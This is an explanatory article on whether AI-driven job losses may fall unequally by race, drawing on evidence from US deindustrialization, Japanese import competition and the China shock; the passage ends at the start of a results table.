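# Who Will Lose Work to AI? Race, Job Loss and the Lessons of Deindustrialization

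## What would it mean for AI job losses to fall unequally by race?

Black, Hispanic, Asian and white workers in the United States hold different mixes of jobs, so a technology that takes over some kinds of work but not others will affect them unequally. Economists have studied such effects mainly in manufacturing, which has lost millions of jobs since 1979. They are now studying whether artificial intelligence (AI) will have such effects too, especially large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models handle office work far more readily than manual work.

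AI job losses could fall unequally by race in several ways. A group may hold more of the jobs that AI can do, its members may be more likely than their colleagues to lose those jobs, or they may spend longer out of work and earn less when they find a new job. A group can face one of these disadvantages without the others. All of them concern rates rather than totals. White workers are the largest group and will almost certainly make up the largest number of people laid off, but that total doesn't show whether a white worker is at higher risk than a Black worker. The group names come from the US census, in which Hispanic people may be of any race. Some studies count Hispanic workers as a separate group, while others include them in the racial groups.

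### Displacement, exposure, automation

Economists call workers displaced if they lost their jobs because their employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished their position. The term excludes people who were fired for misconduct or quit for a better job. The US government has surveyed displaced workers every two years since 1984. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest report, *Worker Displacement* (2026), estimates that 7.4 million workers were displaced from 2023 to 2025. About 3.3 million of them had held the lost job for at least three years. The bureau calls these workers long-tenured and publishes most of its detail on them. Their employers had abolished the position or shift in 44.4% of cases, closed or moved in 32.6%, and run short of work in 22.9%. The survey has no category for AI, so bookkeepers replaced by software would be counted under abolished positions, along with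 people who lost their jobs in ordinary reorganizations.

The definition also misses people who were never hired. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, young people are out of work even though nobody has been displaced. This loss does show up in the employment-to-population ratio, the share of a group's adults who have a job.

Exposure is the extent to which a technology, or a foreign competitor, can do the work in a job. An exposure index scores each occupation on this. One of the most widely cited indexes comes from "GPTs are GPTs", a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. It counts a task as directly exposed if a language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, according to *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter. A highly exposed job may therefore still need a person for every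 task. The *Economic Index June 2026 report* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, separates this theoretical exposure from observed exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. The two can differ a good deal. Several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on current use, according to an analysis from the think tank Brookings.

Automation means AI does a task in place of a worker, while augmentation means AI helps the worker do it. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) describes augmentation as "collaborative interaction where the AI complements the user's abilities". Anthropic classed 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai site in November 2025 as augmentation and 45% as automation, but found that automation dominates among business customers who connect their own software to Claude.

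Whether AI automates work or augments workers doesn't settle whether jobs will be lost. Imas's newsletter gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If better tools let each worker make ten, but customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine workers lose their jobs even though no machine replaced them. If the tools lower the price and that brings in enough new customers, the firm hires instead. Economists call the responsiveness of sales to price the elasticity of demand. When it is above 1, a price cut raises sales more than proportionally.

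### Three places where a racial gap can enter

A simple piece of accounting keeps these ideas apart. For any group *g*, the expected loss per worker is a sum over all occupations *o*:

expected loss of *g* = Σ *s*(*g*,*o*) × *p*(*g*,*o*) × *c*(*g*,*o*)

Here *s* is the share of the group that works in occupation *o*, *p* is the chance that a group member in that occupation is displaced, and *c* is the average loss per displaced worker, for instance in earnings. The formula is true by definition, so it can't explain a racial gap in expected loss by itself, but it shows that any such gap must come from a difference in at least one of the three factors.

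The first reflects occupational segregation, the uneven spread of racial groups across occupations. The second can differ even between people with the same job title, because they may work for different firms, have different seniority, or answer to a manager who discriminates. The third depends on how fast a person finds work again and at what wage. It varies widely within every group. Of the long-tenured workers in the 2026 survey who had gone from one full-time job to another, about half earned at least as much as before.

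Take an invented case in which AI costs jobs only in clerical work.

| | Group A | Group B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group in clerical work | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Chance of displacement there | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Average loss per displaced worker | $20,000 | $40,000 | 2 |
| Expected loss per worker in the group | $600 | $1,200 | 2 |

Group B loses twice as much as Group A despite being a third less exposed. Someone who saw only the exposure figures in the first row would have expected Group A to lose more. Similarly, a study of Japanese import competition in the 1970s and 1980s found that Black workers in American factories were no more exposed than white workers but were hit much harder.

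The ratios in the last column can be multiplied together when a single occupation is at risk, but not when hundreds are, because a group may face its highest risks in jobs that few of its members hold. Losses then have to be calculated for each occupation and added up. Researchers rarely have all three numbers for every group and every job, so they usually measure one or two and assume the rest. The total also leaves out workers who keep their jobs at lower pay and would-be workers whom nobody hired.

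### What an exposure index can and cannot stand in for

A study that ranks racial groups by AI exposure computes something simpler than the full sum. It gives each occupation a score *e* and averages the scores, weighted by the group's job shares: Σ *s*(*g*,*o*) × *e*(*o*). This average omits the loss per displaced worker. It also replaces the chance of displacement with an estimate of technical capability, which is the same for everyone in the occupation.

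What AI can do is a poor guide to who will lose work, partly because jobs bundle tasks together. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb's model of "O-ring automation", named after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, calculates a job's output by multiplying the quality of its tasks, so one botched task spoils the whole. Suppose a worker divides eight hours evenly among four tasks, and quality rises in proportion to time spent. If software takes over one task, the worker can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the other three instead of two hours, improving each by a third. If the software matches the worker's old quality, output rises by a factor of (4/3)³, or about 2.4. Output still rises if the software is worse than the worker, as long as it exceeds about 42% of the worker's old quality. The worker becomes more valuable, and pay may well go up.

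The same logic suggests that jobs made of very few tasks are at high risk. A long-haul trucker mostly drives, so little of the job is left once the truck drives itself. The employer also has more reason to pay for the last step of automation than for any earlier one, because only the last step saves the whole wage. Imas's newsletter therefore argues that a trucker may be in more danger than a management consultant, even though an index scores the consultant as far more exposed. This argument is theoretical and has not yet been tested against employment figures. If it is right, an index could misjudge which racial groups are most at risk, as well as which occupations.

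Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report published by OpenAI, tried to quantify the gap between exposure and risk. Richmond considered whether AI could do much of each occupation's work, whether the job would still need a person, and whether demand would grow if the service became cheaper. Court reporters, for example, rank among the five most exposed occupations on some measures, but are still needed because most jurisdictions require a human to certify the transcript. Richmond estimates that AI could be used extensively in occupations that account for 54% of US jobs, but that only a third of those jobs (18% of the total) face a relatively high short-term risk of automation. Another 24% of US jobs are in occupations that would reorganize, possibly with fewer workers, and 12% are in occupations that could grow. These percentages are rough because Richmond used a language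 model to judge both the need for a person and the response of demand, and Richmond does not offer them as forecasts.

Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes AI exposure scores as conjecture rather than measurement. It cites work by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico, who found that scores produced by language models change substantially depending on which model does the rating.

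An index also assumes that one score fits everyone in an occupation. Younger and less experienced workers tend to do a narrower set of tasks than their seniors, according to *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), so two people with the same title and score can face different risks. If the Black workers in an occupation are on average newer to it than the white workers, the index will miss part of the difference in their risk.

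### Comparing places

Economists study how a past shock actually affected workers by comparing places. They usually compare commuting zones, which are groups of counties within which most people both live and work. A commuting zone serves as a local labor market because workers whose plant shuts will mostly look for their next job inside it.

For trade, the size of the shock in each zone is its import exposure. Each industry's rise in imports, as a percentage of its market, is multiplied by the share of the zone's workers in that industry, and the results are added up. If toy imports rise by 10% of the toy market, a town with 20% of its workers in toy making has an exposure of 0.20 × 10, or 2 points. A town with 5% of its workers in toy making has an exposure of half a point.

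Suppose that over the next ten years the share of adults with a job falls by 3 points in the first town and by 1.5 points in the second. The towns differ by 1.5 points in both exposure and employment change, so the estimate is that each point of exposure lowers employment by one point. Running the same comparison separately for Black and white residents shows whether the same shock reduced employment more for one group. This method assumes that the towns are otherwise alike. If the more exposed towns also had older plants or worse schools, the estimate would include their effects too.

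Gould (2018), in *The impact of manufacturing employment decline on black and white Americans*, used a version of this method to compare cities and states with large manufacturing declines to those with small ones from 1960 to 2010. Because these places could also differ in other ways, Gould checked that the results held after controlling for changes in each city's population and for the share of workers in services or unions.

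Such a comparison yields a relative effect. If cheap toys left every family with more money to spend, and the extra spending added one point to employment in both towns, the falls would shrink to 2 points and half a point. The difference would still be 1.5 points, so the estimate would not change. The subtraction removes any effect that is the same everywhere, whether it creates or destroys jobs, so multiplying the estimate by the country's average exposure does not give the national job loss.

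Evidence of local effects is not enough to establish the national effect. In *The China shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that local labor markets exposed to Chinese imports had low wages and high unemployment for at least a decade. Nationally, they could report only that employment had fallen in the exposed industries and that offsetting gains elsewhere had not yet appeared.

Economists may have fewer sharply different places to compare when they study AI. Exposure to Chinese imports varied enormously from place to place, whereas office and clerical jobs exist nearly everywhere, as Brookings notes. A displaced clerk may therefore find other work nearby, which many displaced factory workers could not do.

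### The decline of factory work

American deindustrialization can be dated from either 1953 or 1979. Outside the Second World War, manufacturing's share of nonfarm jobs peaked at 32% in May 1953, but the number of factory jobs kept growing, unevenly, until June 1979, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counted 19.6 million. About 2.9 million of those jobs were gone by December 1982, and the total then stayed between 16.7 and 18.1 million until the end of the century. The steepest fall was from 17.3 million in January 2000 to 11.5 million in February 2010, a loss of one job in three. Employment has recovered a little since, to 12.7 million in October 2026, or about 8% of nonfarm jobs, according to the BLS. *The fall of employment in the manufacturing sector* (Hernandez, 2018) put output at least 5% above its 2000 level, produced with more machinery and far fewer people.

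### Whom the evidence covers

Most research on race and lost factory work compares Black and white men in the United States, largely because of the available data. The US census has recorded race since 1790, so researchers can follow groups city by city over many decades, whereas the French census does not ask about race. Other groups in the US are harder to follow over such long periods because the census began asking every household about Hispanic origin only in 1980, and Asian Americans made up less than 1% of the population in 1970. The research focuses on men because manufacturing offered high pay to men with little schooling. The earlier studies that Gould cites dealt with the wages and employment of Black men in the 1970s and 1980s. Gould also followed women and children, but men had held most of the lost jobs.

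These gaps matter for AI because women hold most clerical jobs, and the history of factory closures offers little evidence about what happens when a Black or Hispanic woman loses office work. Smaller groups are hard to measure even today. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the share of long-tenured displaced Asian workers who had found a new job rose by 21.8 percentage points to 85.3% between the January 2024 and January 2026 surveys, while the rates for white, Black and Hispanic workers barely changed. A small sample probably accounts for a good part of that rise, since a real improvement of that size in only one group would be surprising. Most exposure indexes rank Asian workers as the most exposed group or close to it, yet they are among the groups with the least evidence on how displacement affects them.

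## Why did the factory losses of the 1970s and 1980s hurt Black workers most?

Black men in the United States had been catching up with white men for more than a decade when factory jobs began to disappear in large numbers. Their median earnings rose from 52% of the white median in 1962 to 70% in 1976. By 1984 the ratio had fallen to 61%, roughly its 1968 level (Batistich and Bond, 2019, *Stalled Racial Progress and Japanese Trade in the 1970s and 1980s*). (The white median includes Hispanic white men because the survey did not record Hispanic origin in its early years.) Black men also became less likely to have a job or to look for one. The reversal is puzzling because Black workers were still gaining on white workers in schooling.

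Much of Black workers' earlier progress had come from factory jobs. *The Unmaking of the Black Blue-Collar Middle Class* (Lazonick, Moss and Weitz, 2021) reports that at the start of the 1960s employers kept many Black workers in the worst-paid unskilled jobs and often denied them the seniority rights that protected white workers from layoffs. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 and strong demand for labor changed that. The number of Black operatives, the semiskilled workers who run machines and drive vehicles, rose from about 1.4 million in 1960 to 2.1 million in 1980. The number in skilled crafts more than doubled, to about a million. Most of these workers had no more than a high school education, and a union job at a large manufacturer gave them health insurance, a pension and a middle-class wage.

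Black men also had more to lose from leaving a factory. Gould, in *Torn Apart?* (2021), the full account of the city comparison begun in 2018, estimates that in 1970 manufacturing paid Black men 15.7% more than retail did, after adjusting for age and education. For white men the premium was 9.9%. Gould's census figures for US-born men aged 25 to 55 show how the share working in manufacturing changed:

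| Year | Black men | All men |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 21.3% | 27.7% |
| 1970 | 23.2% | 26.7% |
| 1980 | 25.2% | 25.7% |
| 1990 | 18.6% | 21.5% |
| 2000 | 15.8% | 18.5% |
| 2010 | 10.4% | 13.8% |

Black men were still moving into factory work in the 1970s, while the share of all men who worked in factories was already falling. By 1980, Black men were almost as likely as men overall to work in a factory. Over the next ten years, the share fell by 6.6 percentage points among Black men, compared with 4.2 points among all men.

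Other figures seem to contradict this. Lazonick and colleagues reproduce estimates by John Schmitt and Ben Zipperer in which manufacturing's share of the Black labor force fell from 22.6% in 1979–82 to 18.3% in 1988–92, while its share of the white labor force fell almost as much, from 22.5% to 18.3%. But these estimates include women, and they count only people who have a job or are looking for one, which leaves out men who lost factory jobs and stopped looking. Since many Black men left the labor force in these years, the estimates probably understate Black men's losses.

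### Cities that lost their factories

The sociologist William Julius Wilson gave the best-known explanation of the reversal. In *When Work Disappears* (1996), he argued that the loss of factory jobs had left Black men in the inner cities without work, and that poverty and the decline of marriage followed. By Wilson's figures, which Lazonick and colleagues cite, about 38% of employed Black men in their twenties worked in manufacturing in 1973, but only 20% did in 1987. By then, many more worked in retail and services, where annual earnings were 25 to 30% lower. Other scholars, including Lawrence Mead, thought Black men had become less willing to take low-wage work.

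Comparing cities helps to tell these accounts apart, because there is no obvious reason why willingness to work should have fallen most in the cities that lost the most factory jobs. Gould's comparison of metropolitan areas uses this equation:

*y*(*i*,*t*) = *α* × *MFG*(*i*,*t*) + *β* × *X*(*i*,*t*) + *μ*(*i*) + *δ*(*t*) + *ε*(*i*,*t*)

Here *y* is an outcome for one racial group in city *i* and year *t*, such as the employment rate of Black men, and *MFG* is the share of the group's men who work in manufacturing. *X* adjusts for age, *μ* accounts for permanent differences between cities, *δ* accounts for nationwide changes over time, and *ε* is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient *α* therefore shows whether a group did worse than usual in cities where its factory share fell faster than usual.

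A city's factories might also close because the city is declining for other reasons. To guard against this, Gould predicted each city's factory share from its initial mix of 16 manufacturing industries and how those industries later fared in the rest of the country. A steel town's predicted share falls when steelmaking shrinks elsewhere, and the town's own schools or politics could hardly have caused that shrinkage. Economists call this kind of predictor a shift-share instrument.

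The table applies Gould's main estimates, which use the actual factory shares, to a 15-percentage-point fall in the factory share. Among all men, that share fell by about 14 points from 1960 to 2010.

| Outcome | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Men's wages | −14.7% | −3.0%* |
| Men's employment rate | −5.9 points | −1.7 points |
| Men who have never married | +4.7 points | 0.0 points* |
| Women who have never married | +5.6 points | +0.6 points* |
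| Women in poverty | +10.0 points | +2.8 points |
| Women who are single mothers | +3.5 points | +0.8 points* |
| Children in poverty | +11.4 points | +4.6 points |
| Children living with one parent | +5.1 points | +1.2 points* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In this table Black men's wages fall about five times as much as white men's, but that ratio depends heavily on the method. Using predicted factory shares instead of actual ones, wages fall about 24% for Black men and 11% for white men. Employment falls several times as much for Black men as for white men under either method. Gould also found that a 15-point fall in the factory share raised the death rate of Black men aged 10 to 64 by 1.67 per thousand, but found no measurable change for white men.

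The factory losses also hurt Black workers outside manufacturing. Even at the peak, only about a quarter of Black men worked in manufacturing, so an average wage loss of nearly 15% must include men in other jobs. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, and a town with fewer factory wages has less to spend in its shops and on its schools. Black women's wages fell by about as much as Black men's, although men held most of the factory jobs. These patterns fit Wilson's account well.

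These estimates don't prove that factory losses caused all of the harm, because the cities with the most factories in 1960 lost the most factory jobs afterwards and may have had other troubles. When Gould allowed such cities to follow their own trends, several of the estimated effects shrank but remained statistically significant.

The effect of factory losses on the racial wage gap also depends on the period studied. A 15-point fall in the factory share widened the gap by about 13% in data starting in 1960, about 8% in data starting in 1980, and about 6% in data starting in 1990. The effect on the employment gap did not weaken in this way. Something about the earlier decades seems to have made the loss of factory work especially harmful to Black men's wages.

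### What Japanese imports did

Gould's estimates combine every cause of factory decline, from better machinery to foreign competition. Batistich and Bond isolated the effect of Japanese imports. Between 1975 and 1986 American imports of Japanese manufactured goods grew by an average of $8.5 billion a year, and their share of US spending on manufactures rose from 1.1% to 3.5%. The surge ended in the late 1980s, after the dollar fell, the US restricted trade and Japanese firms began building factories in America.

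Batistich and Bond studied working-age men in 358 commuting zones, each home to at least 500 working-age Black men in both 1970 and 1990. They measured a zone's exposure in dollars of new imports per worker:

exposure of zone *i* = Σ [*L*(*i*,*j*) / *L*(US,*j*)] × Δ*M*(*j*) / *L*(*i*)

For each industry *j*, the term in brackets is the zone's share of the industry's American workers, and Δ*M* is the national rise in Japanese imports. Their product is the zone's part of the new competition. The zone's exposure is the sum of these products over 380 industries, divided by *L*(*i*), the number of workers in the zone. For example, if imports of television sets rise by $1 billion and a zone has 5% of the country's television workers, its part is $50 million. If the zone has 25,000 workers, television imports add $2,000 per worker to its exposure.

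Rising imports can be a result of an industry's decline as well as a cause. If American carmakers had simply become worse at making cars, their customers would have bought Japanese ones, and a comparison of zones would wrongly attribute to Japanese competition jobs that the carmakers were losing anyway. To deal with this, Batistich and Bond looked at what Japan sold to six other rich countries: Australia, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland. If Japan was gaining customers in an industry there too, Japanese firms in that industry had probably improved. Batistich and Bond combined these sales with each zone's mix of industries in 1960, before the surge, to predict the zone's exposure to Japanese imports, and used only the predicted part to estimate the effect on jobs.

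This method would still give the wrong answer if some worldwide change had hurt American firms and helped Japanese ones at the same time. The oil shocks of the 1970s could have done this, since they turned buyers everywhere toward the small cars that Japan already made. But the results held when Batistich and Bond left out cars and computers. They also found no sign that the zones that later faced the most imports had already been losing factory jobs in the 1960s.

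In the 2019 draft, each additional $1,000 of imports per worker lowered the share of Black men with a factory job by 0.59 percentage points and raised the share of white men with one by 0.19 points. Total manufacturing employment did not change measurably after controlling for the size of a zone's manufacturing sector and the makeup of its workforce.

The average Black worker lived in a zone with $1,413 of new imports per worker, compared with $1,601 for the average white worker, so location does not explain why Black workers were hurt most. Black workers also do not appear to have been concentrated in the harder-hit industries, although the industry categories of the time were broad.

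The gains for white workers are less certain than the losses for Black workers. The abstract of the published article, Batistich and Bond (2023), mentions only the losses, and Chicago Policy Review's summary of the working paper, *What Japanese Imports in the 1980s Can Tell Us About Employment Today*, reports no evidence of a change for white workers. Even in the 2019 draft, the evidence of Black losses is stronger for the 1970s, while the evidence of white gains is stronger for the 1980s. The findings therefore don't support a simple account in which white workers took over the jobs that Black workers lost.

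Much of the damage came after the factory jobs had gone. In the draft's estimates, each $1,000 of imports raised the share of Black men outside the labor force by 0.45 percentage points but did not raise Black unemployment. There was at best weak evidence that Black men found work in other sectors. The unemployment rate therefore would not have shown most of the harm. Weekly wages would not have shown it either, because the racial wage gap among men with earnings did not widen. When Batistich and Bond included men who earned nothing, the gap in median earnings grew by about 3.6% for each $1,000 of imports.

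These comparisons do not follow individual workers. Many of the men in the 1990 census were still children in 1970, so some of the drop in employment must reflect young men whom factories never hired, rather than workers who lost their jobs.

The published article compares a commuting zone at the 90th percentile of exposure to Japanese imports with one at the 10th. The difference in estimated effects between the two zones equals 36–46% of the rise in Black men's nonparticipation in the labor force relative to white men's, and 78–96% of the relative decline in Black men's median earnings. Most places were less exposed than the harder-hit zone, so these figures don't mean that Japanese imports caused nearly all of the national decline in relative earnings. The draft instead estimated that if Japanese imports had stayed at their 1970 level, the gap would have grown 17–23% less for nonparticipation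 and 34–44% less for earnings.

Japanese competition helps much more to explain why Black and white men's fortunes diverged than why factory jobs declined. Multiplying the draft's estimate by the average Black worker's exposure gives a fall of about 0.8 percentage points in the share of Black men with factory work. In Gould's data that share fell by 4.6 points from 1970 to 1990, so Japanese imports would account for less than a fifth of the decline. The two studies cover slightly different age groups, and comparisons between zones leave out anything that affected the whole country equally, but the rough proportion is clear enough.

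### Schooling and the new factory jobs

Batistich and Bond think the same imports affected Black and white men differently because the imports changed the kind of worker manufacturers wanted to hire. Japanese firms competed through better management as well as lower costs. According to Lazonick and colleagues, Japanese manufacturers trained shop-floor workers to solve production problems with engineers, whereas American firms had left such problems to managers and technical staff. An American manufacturer under pressure could copy some of these practices or close its least productive plants, and either response could reduce its need for workers with little schooling.

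The draft's figures on who worked in manufacturing fit this account. For each $1,000 of imports per worker, the share of factory jobs held by people with more than a high school education rose by 0.89 percentage points. Production workers with some college accounted for 0.65 points of that rise, and engineers' share also grew. Production jobs remained the same share of manufacturing employment, so employers seem to have hired more educated people for those jobs rather than replacing production workers with office staff.

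Black workers were badly placed for such a change. In 1970, 60% of Black manufacturing workers had not finished high school, compared with 38% of white ones. Black manufacturing workers were also more likely to hold production jobs (84%, compared with 66% of white ones), and within production they had on average half a year less schooling than white workers.

Black workers were no more exposed than white workers by place or industry, which are all that Batistich and Bond's measure covers. But they were clearly more exposed by type of job, because they did more of the production work and had less of the schooling that employers now wanted. An index that scored occupations, as today's AI exposure indexes do, would have captured part of this difference, but not the gap in schooling among production workers.

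Results by education support the skill explanation, except among white men without a high school diploma. Where imports rose, Black men without a diploma lost many factory jobs, and roughly half of that loss was matched by a rise in the number outside the labor force. Among high school graduates, the effects were small for both races. The gains in factory employment went to men with some college, particularly white men, most of whom moved from other sectors. If schooling alone explained these results, white men without a diploma should have fared as badly as Black men without one. But their loss of factory work was too small to distinguish from zero, and they made large gains in employment outside manufacturing.

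Batistich and Bond suggest that Black workers had learned less than white workers from each year of schooling. More than half of the Black workers in the North had moved there from the South, where they had attended segregated schools. In 1940 those schools had 25% more pupils per teacher than Southern white schools, and their terms were 10% shorter. If poor schooling made workers vulnerable, Southern-born Black men should have lost more than Black men born elsewhere. In the 185 commuting zones with enough men from both groups, imports clearly reduced employment among Southern-born Black men, while there was only mild evidence of harm to other Black men.

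The comparison is only suggestive. Many Southern-born men living in the North in 1990 had arrived as children and gone to school there. The Great Migration out of the South had ended by 1970, so the Southern-born in Northern cities were probably older than other Black workers. Older men may find it harder to start again in a new trade. Batistich and Bond say they cannot rule out every other reason for the difference between Black and white dropouts.

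If the skill explanation is right, discrimination still contributed to the losses, but much of it happened earlier, when Southern states gave Black children shorter school terms and more crowded classrooms. A shift toward educated workers can explain why Black dropouts lost factory jobs, but it doesn't readily explain why white dropouts found work elsewhere while Black dropouts left the labor force. Worse schools may be the reason, but employers outside manufacturing who preferred white applicants would have produced the same pattern.

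### Trade or technology?

Employers would probably have moved toward better-educated workers even without Japanese competition. Economists before Batistich and Bond had mostly blamed skill-biased technical change, meaning new technology that raises the relative demand for educated workers. Batistich and Bond accept that it was the main force behind the broad changes in manufacturing. The effects of trade and technology are hard to separate, since a firm may install new machinery because of foreign competition.

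Two earlier studies looked at industrial change as a whole. As Gould notes, John Bound and Richard Freeman (1992) and Bound and Harry Holzer (1993) both linked the decline of manufacturing to lower wages and employment among Black men in the 1970s and 1980s. Both studies estimated how much of the change in pay and employment came from some industries shrinking while others grew. Bound and Holzer were among several researchers who found that a fall in the demand for labor hurt Black workers disproportionately. But they inferred demand from national changes in each industry's employment, which can't separate jobs lost to imports from jobs lost to automation.

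A 1997 study by Reardon, cited by Batistich and Bond, found that changes in the skills used within industries harmed Black workers more in the 1980s than the shift of jobs between industries. This agrees with the evidence on Japanese trade, though Reardon held technology responsible. For Black workers without a diploma, the cause made little practical difference, because trade and technology were both reducing the number of factory jobs open to them when they had only recently gained access to the better ones.

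### Location, unions and prejudice

Factory jobs did not move from central cities to suburbs in response to imports, so distance from work does not seem to explain why Black workers were hurt most. The economist John Kain proposed in 1968 that Black workers had trouble finding jobs because employers were located far from the neighborhoods where Black people lived, an idea known as spatial mismatch. Batistich and Bond tested it in the 167 commuting zones that contained a central city. Each $1,000 of imports per worker raised the Black share of the central city's population by 1.6 percentage points, as white residents left and Black residents moved in. But neither the censuses of factories in 1972 and 1987 nor the figures on where factory workers lived showed that manufacturing moved to the suburbs as well.

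This is evidence against mismatch as the reason Japanese imports had unequal effects. It is little help in judging the harm that suburbanization may have done for other reasons, since many manufacturers had moved to the suburbs long before the imports arrived. That earlier movement had mixed results for Black workers. According to Lazonick and colleagues, many got jobs in suburban plants and left the inner cities to live closer to work.

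Unions may have protected factory jobs, but Batistich and Bond found no evidence that they protected white workers more than Black workers. They estimated union membership in each state from Gallup polls taken between 1967 and 1972, then tested whether imports had done less damage where unions were strong. These state estimates are crude, because two factories in the same state can have very different unions. Black workers were also more likely than white workers to be union members throughout the 1970s and 1980s. In 1983, 36% of Black men and 27% of white men were members.

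Although unions favored white members, Black men had relied more than white men on jobs that paid a middle-class income without requiring a college education, and the number of these jobs fell as union membership did. Lazonick and colleagues found that 31.6% of Black men were in unions in 1983–87 and 27.6% in 1988–92. The share for white men fell from 24.2% to 21.1%. The drop was somewhat larger for Black men in percentage points but almost the same in proportion, so on these figures the decline of unions seems to have contributed to Black workers' losses without being the main source of the racial gap.

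Prejudice is harder to measure, so Batistich and Bond used the 1968 vote for George Wallace, who ran for president on a segregationist platform, as a gauge. Black factory workers seemed, if anything, to have suffered less from imports where Wallace did well. One would expect the opposite if managers had used the crisis as an excuse to dismiss Black workers. Wallace's popularity in the South could have distorted the result, but it was similar when they compared zones only within the same part of the country.

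That is useful evidence against one kind of discrimination, but it concerns how many Black men worked in factories, not how other employers treated them when they later applied for work. A county's votes are also an imperfect guide to the opinions of the people who hire there. Prejudice among managers may still be one reason so many Black dropouts ended up outside the labor force.

### Plant closings in cars and steel

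Civil rights officials were already worried about the closures in June 1981, when the Illinois Advisory Committee to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights submitted *Shutdown*, a report on how plant closings and corporate relocations affected minority employment in the state. American manufacturers had usually laid off their newest workers in a recession and called them back when orders recovered. In the early 1980s they began to close whole plants permanently. Daniel Hamermesh, whom Lazonick and colleagues cite, estimated that each year in the 1980s closings displaced about half a million workers who had been in their jobs for at least three years.

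The car industry had some of the worst losses. Employment peaked in 1978, and by June 1980 American carmakers had permanently closed nine major plants within a year, eliminating 15,000 jobs. Another 239,050 workers were on indefinite layoff. That month Ford ended production at its assembly plant in Mahwah, New Jersey, and 4,500 people lost their jobs.

In 1983, after the worst of the layoffs, Black workers made up 14.2% of the automobile workforce, compared with 9.2% of both the overall labor force and the manufacturing workforce. Closing a car plant was therefore likely to affect more Black workers than closing a plant in an average industry. These figures are only a rough guide, though, because the racial mix could differ greatly from plant to plant.

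Steel employment had been shrinking since the 1960s, but the industry still offered well-paid union jobs in the 1970s. Black workers were gaining better access to these jobs, partly through legal settlements that the big steelmakers signed in 1974. Japanese competition then added to the industry's decline. The American producers that did best in response were minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from iron ore.

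In the early 1980s the economy was adding jobs in places and professions where a laid-off machine operator had little chance of being hired. Total US employment grew by 2.6% from 1980 to 1985, while the number of operators, fabricators and laborers across all industries fell from 20.0 million to 16.8 million. Black workers held 14.7% of these jobs. Over the same five years the number of computer programmers rose from 318,000 to 534,000, but only about 6% of people in computing occupations were Black.

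Lazonick and colleagues think seniority made matters worse. Many Black workers had only recently entered union jobs, so they were often the first to go when an employer laid off part of its workforce. This explanation applies to partial layoffs but not to a closure like Mahwah, where workers with twenty years' service lost their jobs along with the newest recruits. If closures widened the racial gap, it must have been because of which plants shut or because Black workers had more trouble finding new jobs.

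Some of the new car jobs were far from the old ones. Honda opened a plant in Marysville, Ohio, in 1982, Nissan in Smyrna, Tennessee, in 1983, and Toyota in Georgetown, Kentucky, in 1988. A worker laid off in New Jersey or Detroit would have had to move to take one of these jobs. But the car industry may not have been typical. Batistich and Bond found no tendency for industries facing more Japanese competition to shift their employment to the South.

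## Why did competition from China after 2000 not repeat the pattern?

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American makers of clothes, toys, furniture and electronics soon faced a surge of cheap imports. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's share of US spending on manufactured goods rose from 2.0% in 2000 to 7.9% in 2007. Japan's share had reached only 3.5% by 1986. Since Black workers had suffered most from Japanese competition, one might have expected them to suffer most again.

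In *Racial and Ethnic Inequality and the China Shock*, Kahn, Oldenski and Park (2022) found that Chinese competition narrowed the gap between Black and white employment rates and, for some years, widened the gap between Hispanic and white rates. They compared 722 commuting zones, which cover the whole mainland United States, using the 2000 census and the Census Bureau's annual surveys from 2005 to 2018. The study covers people aged 16 to 64 and counts Hispanic people of any race as a separate group. Kahn and colleagues published a revised version in 2026 with somewhat different figures.

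A group can lose more than others because the shock reaches more of its members (exposure) or because the same shock harms them more (response). Kahn and colleagues estimated these two effects separately.

### Exposure

In 2000, 8.3% of white, 7.2% of Hispanic and 5.7% of Black working-age people had a manufacturing job. (The published version puts the shares at 11.0%, 9.6% and 8.3%, in the same order.) To calculate each group's exposure, Kahn and colleagues took the usual import-exposure formula and replaced the zone's overall job mix with the group's own:

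exposure of group *g* in zone *i* = Σ [*L*(*g*,*i*,*j*) / *L*(*g*,*i*)] × Δ*M*(*j*) / *D*(*j*)

The term in brackets is the share of the group's workers in the zone who work in industry *j*. Δ*M* is the rise in imports from China between 2000 and 2012, and *D* is the size of the American market in 2000. If furniture imports rise by 8% of the market, and 10% of a zone's Hispanic workers but 5% of its white workers make furniture, that industry adds 0.8 points to Hispanic exposure and 0.4 to white exposure.

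Average exposure was 0.91 points for white workers, 0.78 for Black workers and 1.10 for Hispanic workers. Between two-thirds and four-fifths of the Black–white difference came from where people lived. Many Black workers lived in places such as Atlanta, Washington and New Orleans, which faced little new competition from China, although Chicago and Raleigh were exceptions. The industries people worked in mattered less. Car making employed 1.4% of Black workers and 1.2% of white workers, and Chinese car imports hardly rose.

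Hispanic workers also tended to live in less exposed places, but they worked in more exposed industries. About 0.9% of them made clothing, compared with 0.2% of white workers, and they were also overrepresented in making toys and furniture.

### Response

To measure the response, Kahn and colleagues compared how employment changed in more and less exposed zones, and let the effect differ by group:

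Δ log *y*(*g*,*i*,*t*) = [*β* + *β*(*g*)] × exposure(*i*,*t*) + controls

Here *y* is the share of the group's adults with a job, *β* is the effect of one point of exposure on white workers, and *β*(*g*) is the additional effect on Black or Hispanic workers. Exposure is measured for the whole zone because when a plant closes, nearby businesses such as restaurants lose customers too. Kahn and colleagues predicted exposure from China's sales to eight other rich countries. The study of Japanese trade had used Japan's sales in much the same way.

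The table adds the two coefficients to give the effect of one point of exposure on each group, averaged over 2005–2018.

| Outcome | White | Black | Hispanic |
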